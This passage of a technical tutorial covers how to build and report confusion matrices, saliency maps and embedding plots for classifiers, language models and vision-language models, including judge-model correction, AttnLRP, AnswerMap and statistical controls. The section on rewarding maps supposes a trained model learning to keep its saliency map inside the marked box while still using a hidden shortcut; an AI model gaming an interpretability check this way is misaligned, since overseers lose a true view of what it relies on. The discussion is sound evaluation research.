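People also have trouble using explanations to spot individual mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports studies with nearly 1,000 participants on Grad-CAM and three types of network designed to explain their own predictions. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its explanation but without the class names, and had to choose the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations carried some information, but not enough to rely on. Participants still wanted a network to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate before they would give up the explanations.

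HIVE does not test shortcuts directly, since a network can make a mistake for many other reasons. Kim and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Fel, Colin and colleagues that comes closer. Participants first saw a network's predictions with explanations, then had to predict its answers for new images without explanations. Someone who has understood that a network relies on snow should be able to predict that it will call a husky in the snow a wolf. This tests understanding better than asking whether a map looks convincing, and a researcher can run a small version with a few colleagues.

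In a more recent user study (2026), Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate 60 saliency maps each on whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Those ratings measure how plausible the maps are, and maps from a network with a shortcut could score well on both. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants looked for faults by marking the concepts that a network should not use. But they had been told in the instructions that the networks had shortcuts, with wolves and snow as an example, so they were in the same position as the people who had received a warning.

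It helps to know about a possible shortcut in advance. Before opening any saliency maps, researchers can list features that might go with a class, such as tags, borders, rulers, backgrounds and image sharpness, and calculate a spurious score for each. This takes some image editing, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bright patch on a map, and it also works for blur, which the maps hardly show.

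Software can suggest further candidates. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images. In one experiment, some CIFAR-10 training images of dogs contained a small patch, as did some test images of ships. If a network had learned the shortcut, it would classify the patched ships as dogs, and the maps should highlight the patch in the training images that contributed most to the error. That would show the researcher which images to remove or correct, which an ordinary saliency map cannot do. The experiment also varied how many training images had the patch, which is useful because real shortcuts rarely appear in every image of a class.

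*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) searches for concepts that recur in the explanations of sound classifiers, without knowing the shortcut in advance. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in the training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The search clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms for classifiers without a shortcut. For the fourth, wind, it found only "a continuous sound". A researcher could follow this up by removing continuous sounds one at a time from some recordings and checking which removal changed the classifier's answer.

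## Applying the three plots to language and vision-language models

The networks discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A vision-language model works the same way but also takes images as input. For both kinds of model, the researcher has to decide how to sort the answers into classes for a confusion matrix, which output to explain with a saliency map, and how to compute a single embedding of a whole text for an embedding plot. Each of these choices can change the resulting plot.

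### Turning an answer into a class

In an invented example, a researcher shows a vision-language model 100 photographs of maples and 100 of oaks and asks which tree each one shows. A short program then looks for "maple" or "oak" in the replies. Some replies contain both words or neither, and in others the model declines to answer, so the matrix needs two extra columns:

| True class | Maple | Oak | Refused | Unparseable | Total |
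|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Oak | 10 | 85 | 0 | 5 | 100 |

Recall for maples is 60% if every image counts, but 75% if the researcher drops the 20 maples without a usable answer. The same step raises recall for oaks only from 85% to 89%, so it inflates recall more for the class with more unusable replies. Refusals need their own column because a better program may recover an answer from an unparseable reply, but not from a refusal.

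*AnswerMap* (2026), a paper on explaining vision-language models, asked a medical model called Lingshu-7B to point at objects in photographs. For 30% of the requests, the reply contained no readable coordinates. The paper counts these replies as misses and reports an accuracy of 46.7%, which implies that about two thirds of the readable points were correct.

One way to avoid parsing is to read the logits of the first answer token. For yes-or-no questions, *AnswerMap* combines spellings such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES", then applies softmax to the logits for "yes" and "no" alone. This always produces a class, even when the model would have written something else. If "yes" has a probability of 3%, "no" has 1% and other tokens share the remaining 96%, the result for "yes" is 75%. Recording the combined probability of the permitted answers helps identify these cases, and images where it is very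 low can be moved to a column for unusable answers.

The prompt is also part of the classifier. Language models can favour an option because of its place in the list, so "maple or oak?" and "oak or maple?" may produce different matrices. If the model labels 70 maples correctly with one order and 50 with the other, at least 20 answers depended on the order. The number may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The researcher should therefore compare the answers image by image. The same comparison works for different wordings. As with a threshold, the researcher should choose the prompt using separate images and print it in the caption.

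### A language model as judge

Some answers contain no class name to search for, such as a paragraph of legal advice. Researchers often have a second language model mark these as correct or incorrect. That model, the judge, is itself a classifier and needs its own confusion matrix, with human labels as the true classes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, provides one for answers written by GPT-4o. Here are its percentages, with the human labels in the rows:

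| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Incorrect | 0.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Total | 62.1 | 37.9 | 100 |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but it rejected 15% of those that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. As a result, it put GPT-4o's accuracy about ten points below the figure from human grading. According to the study, the judge may mark a factually consistent answer wrong because the answer lacks detail.

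Cohen's kappa for this table is about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two of the study's authors who rated the outputs independently. The gap was smaller in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour, with a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human raters and placed 27 of the judges in its top tier. The raters' average kappa with one another was 0.80. A judge therefore needs checking on the task at hand, even if it did well on others.

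If the error rates are known, the researcher can correct the judge's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. If $q_1$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $q_0$ is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of all answers that it accepts, the corrected accuracy is

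$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For the legal judge, $q_1 = 0.85$ and $q_0 = 0.968$. If it accepted half of a new set of answers, the corrected accuracy would be $0.468 / 0.818$, or 57%. The correction becomes unstable as the judge gets closer to random guessing, because the denominator approaches zero. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues derive therefore accounts for uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$ as well as in the test results.

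Error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. For example, a second model might also be right 72% of the time but write shorter answers, so that the judge accepts only 70% of its correct ones. The judge's raw score for it would be about 51%. Correcting this with the rates for GPT-4o would give 59%, making the second model look 13 points worse than an equally accurate rival. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers not share such rates between models by default, and that they justify it when they do.

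### Choosing the output token

A saliency map for text explains one output token, given everything before it, including the words the model has already written. In the reply "This is an oak", the token to explain is "oak", because a map for "This" would mostly show why the model began a sentence. If the answer consists of several tokens, the researcher can add their log probabilities and explain the total.

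Each input token enters the network as a vector of perhaps 4,000 numbers, so a backward pass returns 4,000 gradients per token. Two common ways to turn these into one score are the length of the gradient vector, which measures sensitivity, and input times gradient, summed over the vector, which measures contribution. If a token has the vector (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1), the length is 1.12 but the sum is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the token is bright on the first map and blank on the second.

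A single logit also mixes several questions. In "Ice bears live in the", some words make any place name likely, while others favour one place in particular. As with maples and oaks, the remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, here those of "Arctic" and "desert". With invented contributions, this contrastive map works like this:

| Input token | To "Arctic" | To "desert" | Difference |
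|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| bears | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| live | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| in | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| the | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The ordinary map for "Arctic" ranks "the" first. On the contrastive map, the contributions of the last three words cancel out, which leaves "Ice" and "bears". The contrastive map is clearer, but it only shows which words matter for predicting "Arctic" over one particular alternative, so the result depends on that alternative. If it were "Antarctic", "Ice" might contribute almost nothing.

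### Relevance propagation for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the chosen logit and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. In a linear layer, where $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i$, input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same, except for the part absorbed by biases and a small stabilising constant.

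Transformers contain steps that this rule does not fit. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half of the relevance of each product to the weight and half to the value. The value's half goes back to the content of the attended token. The weight's half passes through the softmax to the vectors that determined where the attention went. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

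$$R_i^\text{in} = x_i\left(R_i^\text{out} - s_i \sum_j R_j^\text{out}\right).$$

Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector, pass relevance back unchanged, because a direct linear approximation would assign nearly all of it to a constant term that belongs to no token. A token's score is the sum of the relevance of its input numbers. The whole calculation takes about as long as one backward pass.

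Achtibat and colleagues tested the method with deletion, measuring the area between the curves for removing the lowest-ranked and the highest-ranked parts first. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. These are some of the results for a vision transformer and for the language model LLaMa 2-7b:

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Film reviews | Next word, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
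| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input times gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Earlier relevance method (CP-LRP) | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On Wikipedia, SmoothGrad and attention rollout did worse than random, so the words they highlighted most would have misled anyone who trusted them. The photograph results are weaker evidence for the new attention rules than the table suggests, because AttnLRP also used a noise-reducing rule there. When the team gave CP-LRP the same rule, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. The attention rules matter more in the two text columns, where neither method used the noise-reducing rule.

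A later comparison by another team gave more mixed results. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They scaled the log-likelihood of the model's reply so that the full image scored 100 and a blank one 0. On captions for everyday photographs, deleting the top 30% of pixels left a score of 52.9 with AttnLRP, 58.5 with attention rollout and 50.3 with the team's own method. AttnLRP had the best insertion score when the team restored only the top 30% of pixels, but on another data set it had the worst of the seven when they restored only the top 5%.

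The equal split between factors is also somewhat arbitrary. If a network multiplies $a$, $b$ and $c$ in a single step, each receives a third of the relevance. If it first computes $ab$ and then multiplies by $c$, $c$ receives half and the other two a quarter each, although the output is identical. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to older propagation rules. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing versions for transformers ignore the encoding of each token's position, so some relevance is lost. Researchers should therefore still test a word that seems important by replacing it and checking whether the output changes.

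### One embedding for a whole text

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, but an embedding plot of texts requires one vector per text. Researchers usually use the last token's vector or the average of all the token vectors.

In most models that generate text, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. The model computes the next token's logits from the last token's final-layer vector. That vector is the nearest equivalent to a classifier's last hidden layer, and is useful for studying what the model is going to write. But it depends heavily on how the prompt ends. If some prompts end with "Answer:" and others with "Answer in one word:", the plot may separate the prompts by ending instead of by topic. The average of all the tokens' vectors depends less on the ending and is useful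 for studying what a text contains, though it gives early tokens, whose vectors reflect little of the text, as much weight as later ones.

Averaging can turn length into the main feature of the plot. Many prompts wrap each text in a fixed template of instructions. If the text has $m$ tokens with an average vector $c$, and the template has $k$ tokens with an average vector $t$, the overall average is

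$$\bar{h} = \frac{m\,c + k\,t}{m + k}.$$

If an embedding averages all token vectors, including those of a 40-token template, a 10-token text gets 20% of the weight and a 160-token text gets 80%. Let $c$ be the average vector of the text's tokens and $t$ that of the template's. Two texts with the same $c$ but these two lengths are $0.6\,\lVert c - t \rVert$ apart, while two 10-token texts with completely different contents, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are only $0.2\,\lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert$ apart. A projection could easily show a smooth path from short to long texts that looks like a progression in meaning. Averaging only the text's tokens removes this effect, although length can still influence the vectors in other ways.

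Language can dominate in a similar way. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of English and French texts, half about law and half about medicine. If the language averages are 6 units apart in one direction and the topic averages are 2 units apart in another, language adds a variance of $6^2/4 = 9$ and topic adds $2^2/4 = 1$, so the first PCA axis would show language. t-SNE would probably also show two large language groups, since nearly all of a text's nearest neighbours would be in its own language.

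The model could represent law similarly in both languages even if the plot showed no topic clusters. To find out, the researcher can look up each English text's nearest neighbours among the French texts only, and check whether they share its topic. Subtracting each language's average vector before projecting also helps if both languages cover the topics in equal proportions. Otherwise, the subtraction also removes some information about the topic.

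A useful first step is to colour the same projection by length, language and template before colouring it by topic. Shuffling the words within each text provides a control. If the clusters remain, they may reflect vocabulary more than the meaning of the sentences.

### AnswerMap

For questions about images, *AnswerMap* builds a saliency map from the model's own yes-or-no answers. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands and shows the model one band at a time, asking whether the object in question is present. The score of each cell is the product of two probabilities:

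$$M_{ij} = p_i^\text{row}\, p_j^\text{col}$$

With two bands each way, row probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and column probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 give

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.72 \\ 0.02 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the object is probably in the top right. An 8-by-8 map takes 16 questions, compared with 65 runs for occlusion on the same grid. The method needs only the probabilities of the first answer token, and the paper also demonstrates it on a closed model, GPT-6-sol, through its programming interface. Its main weakness is images with two matching objects. If they are in opposite corners, all four probabilities might be 0.9, and every cell scores 0.81, including the two empty ones.

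The first test asks whether the map agrees with the model's own pointing. The model names the coordinates of an object, and the AUC gives the chance that the map ranks that cell above a random one. The second test covers the 8 highest-ranked of the 64 cells in grey and counts how many correct answers change. These are the main results for Qwen3-VL-4B, the first on 800 descriptions of objects and the second on 400 questions about text in photographs:

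| Map | Agreement with pointing (AUC) | Answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% |
| Gradient-based relevancy | 0.656 | 36.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% |

Maps made from a blank image had an AUC of exactly 0.5, and maps made from a different photograph had an AUC of 0.475, so the question alone does not determine where the map peaks. *AnswerMap*'s advantage over occlusion in the deletion test is less certain, because it was less than one percentage point on three other models. However, *AnswerMap* needed a quarter as many runs as occlusion, and deleting the region chosen by either method changed far more answers than deleting a random region.

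Agreement between the map and the model's pointing is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because both show only where the same model locates an object. A model could locate a stop sign correctly both times and still answer "red" to a question about its colour because stop signs are usually red. In the paper, the highest value in the map did not predict whether an answer needed the image at all (AUC 0.49). The deletion test is more relevant because it changes the image and checks the answer itself.

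### Rewarding a model for its maps

Gong and colleagues went a step further and trained a model to produce well-placed maps. Their map adds up what the attention layers carry directly from each image patch to the logit of an output token. If $\alpha_p^{l,h}$ is the attention to patch $p$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, $v_p^{l,h}$ is the vector that the head passes on from that patch, and $u$ is the vector that converts the final activations into the token's logit, then the patch's contribution is

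$$c_p = \sum_{l,h} \alpha_p^{l,h}\; u^\top v_p^{l,h}.$$

The map keeps only positive contributions. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the method replaces the attention weights with products of two sets of weights, one linking the patches to the reasoning and one linking the reasoning to the answer. The map then shows only information that passes through the written reasoning.

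The training set has 8,080 questions, each with a box that marks the relevant part of the image. For each question the model writes eight replies, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has separate parts for a correct answer, the required format, and the share of the map that falls inside the box.

Gong and colleagues report that the average share inside the box rose from 19.3% in the original 7-billion-parameter model to 30.1% after training with the map reward. Training without that reward raised it to 25.3%, so more than half of the gain came from the rest of the training. The map reward also improved average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. About half of that improvement came from one of them, SalBench, in which models must find the odd one out in a picture.

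Training rewarded a higher share inside the box, so the higher share is not independent evidence that the model uses the right region. The formula leaves out indirect routes, such as information that passes through other tokens first. A model could therefore learn to draw its direct contributions from the box while still using the background through those routes. If the boxes on chest X-rays marked the lung, for example, the reward might move the map away from a chest drain without stopping the model from relying on the drain. The shortcut would then be missing from the map, although it might have been visible there before training.

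The main deletion and insertion tests do not rule this out, since the team ran them on a model that had not yet had this training. The team also added noise to different parts of the images, and reports that noise in the relevant region hurt the trained model more than the original, while noise in the background hurt it less. However, the trained model's accuracy fell from its clean-image level by at least as much as the original's in all four conditions, so part of the effect may be a greater sensitivity to noise. In a small study, the average rating that 12 volunteers gave the maps rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5, which shows that the maps became more plausible.

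The gains in accuracy are independent of the map and suggest that the reward taught the model something useful. To learn whether the model also relies more on the marked regions, a researcher should test it with a method not used in the reward. Covering the box, and then an equally large area outside it, would show directly which one the answer depends on.

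## What a single picture leaves out and how to report it

Rewarding a model for well-placed saliency maps can produce maps that omit a feature the model relies on. Plots have a milder form of this weakness even when no model has been trained to improve them. Each plot reduces a lot of information to a small picture, so networks that behave very differently can produce the same one.

### Identical confusion matrices

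Suppose that a test set contains 100 oaks and 100 maples, and that half of the maples are green and half have autumn colours. Two networks recognise every oak but mistake 20 of the maples for oaks, so they share this matrix:

| True class | Predicted maple | Predicted oak |
|---|---|---|
| Maple | 80 | 20 |
| Oak | 0 | 100 |

All of network 1's mistakes are on green maples, and all of network 2's are on autumn ones. In a summer survey where 90% of the maples are green, network 1 would recognise $0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 64\%$ of the maples, and network 2 would recognise 96%. Reweighting the rows by the expected class mix would not reveal this difference, because the ratio of maples to oaks can stay the same while the share of maples that are green changes.

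If a network misclassifies 20 of 100 maple images, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possibilities for which 20 it got wrong, and all of them give the same matrix. A researcher can easily restore the lost information by publishing a file that lists each test image's true label, predicted label and probabilities in one row. Readers can then make a matrix for any subgroup they can identify, or check whether another network fails on the same images.

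### One saliency score, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about the information that saliency maps lose. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole network. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

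The theorem asks whether a feature's score shows what would happen if that feature changed by a moderate amount. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, which must be $f(x) - f(x')$. Here are four invented networks with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
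| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A, B and C get the same score, but slightly raising the input would raise the output of A, lower that of B and leave that of C unchanged. D gets a score of zero although it is as sensitive as A. These are ordinary functions. B, for example, can rise in a straight line to 1.1 at an input of 0.9 and then fall in another straight line through 1.

The same method works with many features. If a network ignores every feature but one, then by linearity that feature gets the score it would have alone, and changing the function far from the input can make this score any number. So for every score and every behaviour near the input, there is a network that has both.

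The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now take any rule that reads the scores and decides between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let its sensitivity be the chance that it detects a falling network and its specificity the chance that it correctly passes a rising one, each measured on the network where the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

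$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1. They cite a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Network D shows why that inference is unsafe.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that the problem extends beyond worst cases like networks B and D, which training might never produce. They prove that for the curves $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, under certain conditions, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on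 some of the tables of measurements, but every method was near chance on the three image sets.

The image results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel. One pixel rarely has much effect on an image network, and people usually read a saliency map by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't test regions.

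Even under the theorem, all these methods describe a linear model correctly, and a gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. A researcher can also run the network on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are needed to detect with over 90% certainty that changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs are enough for one pixel. The number grows so quickly because the test tries random combinations of all ten pixels. Someone who only wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears can remove it and run the network once per image.

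### Neighbourhoods that do not fit on a plane

Projections also discard information, and PCA is the simplest example. Suppose that two skin-cancer networks give each photograph an embedding of three numbers. The first two numbers are the same in both networks and are unrelated to the diagnosis. The third is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign always matches the diagnosis in one network but is unrelated to it in the other. If the third number varies least and is uncorrelated with the others, a two-dimensional PCA plot drops it. The two networks' plots are then identical, even though the first network's embeddings separate the diagnoses perfectly and the second's don't separate them at all. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can also produce the same plot from strongly and weakly clustered data.

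A better projection method could not remove the problem entirely, because some patterns of neighbours do not fit on a plane. Suppose an image has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. A faithful plot would put each of the six within some distance $r$ of the central dot and more than $r$ from the other five. Any two of them would then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so at most five can fit around it. In 2,048 dimensions, 2,048 points can all lie at distance 1 from a centre and about 1.41 from one another.

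Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turn this idea into a general result. They describe a data set by a graph that links neighbouring points. A map preserves the graph if, for some $r$,

$$\text{neighbours are closer than } r, \qquad \text{non-neighbours are at least } \alpha r \text{ apart}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every link by measuring distances on the map. A smaller $\alpha$ allows some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours. For $\alpha = 1$ in ordinary Euclidean space, almost all graphs on $n$ points need at least $n/15 - 1/4$ dimensions, or about 666 for 10,000 points. With a smaller $\alpha$, the required number grows only with the logarithm of $n$, but no fixed number of dimensions is enough for data sets of every size.

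A result that holds for "almost all graphs" need not hold for real data, because it counts every possible graph equally, and a typical one links about half of all pairs at random. In such a graph, each of 10,000 images would have about 5,000 neighbours in no particular pattern, which is nothing like the embeddings of a trained network. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also study graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. With ten neighbours each and $\alpha = 1$, their lower bound for 10,000 points is only 1.5. The plane counts as 3 on their measure of dimension, and the bound exceeds 3 only with more than ten million points. The dimension actually needed may be higher, but this version of the theorem does not prove that a plot with an ordinary number of points must fail.

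Even when the data form clear clusters, the dimension needed to preserve neighbours still grows with the size of the data set, unless nearly all the points within a cluster are neighbours of one another. This is consistent with the proofs that t-SNE can separate well-separated clusters, because those proofs concern whole groups rather than individual neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of the neighbourhoods a plane could preserve, but a researcher can use neighbour overlap to measure the share that a particular plot does preserve.

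### Whether to explain a black box at all

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that optimising explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A team can optimise for plausibility without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by trying six saliency methods and printing the one that best outlines the bird. Confusion matrices are less prone to this problem because the test images and the decision rule determine every count.

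Lipton does not want researchers to abandon post-hoc methods. An explanation can be useful without revealing how the model works, for example when a diagnostic system shows a doctor similar past cases. He asks researchers to state what an explanation is for and to give evidence that it serves that purpose.

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that people should design interpretable models instead. One of Lipton's examples supports her. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk because the hospitals in its data had treated them more aggressively. If doctors used it to decide who needed care, those patients would lose the treatment that had protected them. If the model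 were a short formula, a doctor could see the negative weight for asthma and object, whereas a saliency map might show only that asthma affected one patient's score.

But simple models are not always easy to read. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or heavily processed ones, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. The horse classifier's linear rule did not show that the classifier relied on a source tag. Accuracy matters too, since a less accurate model can harm patients even if its reasoning is clear.

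A team can test Rudin's advice case by case. Before using a network for a serious decision, it can build the best readable model possible and compare the two on held-out data. If a short formula with ten meaningful measurements does about as well, the network is hard to justify. Photographs are a harder case, although Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black-box models. An inspector assessing a company's finished network cannot choose its design and still needs post-hoc methods.

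Others defend simple plots as a source of hypotheses. Lipton makes a similar case for interpreting models in science, where an association can suggest an experiment. On this view a plot can be wrong and still useful, because a bad guess wastes only the time it takes to test it. The argument is sound if someone runs the test, preferably on new images. It is weaker for hypotheses that a plot fails to suggest, since a researcher who sees nothing odd in twenty saliency maps may stop looking for a shortcut. It also applies better to a plot in a notebook than to one in a published paper, where readers will take it as evidence.

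### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand independent tests of pure noise produce about fifty false positives.

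*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem and collects cases in which methods produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Weight-randomisation tests had already shown this for saliency maps. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of candidate features, found seemingly meaningful features in untrained language models. Searches for circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task, have found several incompatible answers even in random networks.

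The paper adds a small demonstration with an untrained copy of BERT, a language model. A simple probe used the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews to predict whether the review was positive, and it did better than chance. Layers with random weights scramble information about the words without erasing it, so the probe could probably still detect words that go with praise or complaint.

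A larger experiment compared trained models with 100 randomised versions of each. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia-160m. The word vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that. The model's layers therefore did learn something about geography, but comparing them only with guessing would overstate how much, because much of the information was already in the word vectors.

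*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, with a margin of error, and test it against a stated alternative. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, the researcher computes it for the trained network and for $B$ randomised ones, and then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks with } T \ge T_\text{trained}}{B + 1}.$$

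Suppose nearest-neighbour accuracy is 92% for a trained network and lower for each of 20 untrained ones. Then $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. If one untrained network reaches 92%, $p$ rises to about 0.095.

The choice of alternative determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while randomising a single block tests whether that block contributed. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have succeeded without a real link between embeddings and labels. The paper calls beating a randomised network a low bar, and a wrong explanation can still pass that test.

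Several explanations may also fit a network's outputs equally well. In the paper's example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces every output, as does one that mentions only B. More test inputs can't distinguish these explanations, but intervening on the units can. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation with only B can't account for. Until someone does this, the correct report is that either unit would be enough to explain the outputs.

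The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on what a probe can learn, were statistical remedies, which is a reason to doubt that better methods will solve these problems without so much statistics. It also argues that interpretable models need controls when people judge them by their usefulness. But it exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand, so it allows plots that only suggest hypotheses.

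### A reporting routine

For a plot that supports a claim, these six items give readers most of what the picture leaves out:

1. State the question, including the class, output or layer it concerns. Make clear whether the claim describes the test images, predicts results on new ones or names a cause.
2. Choose the displayed examples by a rule, such as a random draw, and report the rule. If only 10% of 200 saliency maps look sensible, a team can still fill a figure with twenty sensible ones. Four maps drawn at random would all look sensible about once in 10,000 tries.
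3. List the settings and random seeds, including the settings that the team tried and rejected.
4. Report a control in the same units as the main result.
5. Give the uncertainty, both over test images and over several retrained networks.
6. Describe the intervention and its result, alongside an equally large change elsewhere. If nobody has intervened, write that down.

Most of these steps take little time or compute. Many controls need no retraining, and a bootstrap can reuse saved activations. Retraining takes much more, and a team that can train only one network should limit its claims to that network. An exploratory plot can skip most of these steps if its caption describes it as exploratory.

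### Three captions rewritten

The numbers in these captions are invented. A confusion matrix for the trees might carry the caption "The network cannot tell maples from oaks." A better version is:

> These are one network's predictions (most probable class) for 100 maples and 100 oaks held out of training. The network labelled 20 maples as oaks (95% interval 13% to 29%). Four networks trained with other seeds made 16 to 25 such errors, and three people made 2 to 4. All 20 mislabelled maples were green, but nobody has tested whether colour caused the errors.

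The original is false, since the network recognised 80 of the maples. The new caption also gives readers the subgroup that the matrix hides.

For a saliency map, an overclaiming caption is "The network diagnoses a collapsed lung from the edge of the lung." It could become:

> These maps show integrated gradients for the "collapsed lung" logit (black baseline, 300 steps) on four X-rays drawn at random from 60 held-out cases. Over all 60, blurring the highlighted tenth of the image lowered the logit by 2.1 on average (95% interval 1.6 to 2.6), while blurring a random tenth lowered it by 0.4. In a network with random weights, both drops were 0.3.

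Readers now know how the team chose the four images and what happened in the other 56. The claim is also narrower, describing the effect of blurring one region instead of a method of diagnosis.

An embedding plot often comes with something like "The network understands that cats and dogs are related." A better caption reports measurements from the full embeddings:

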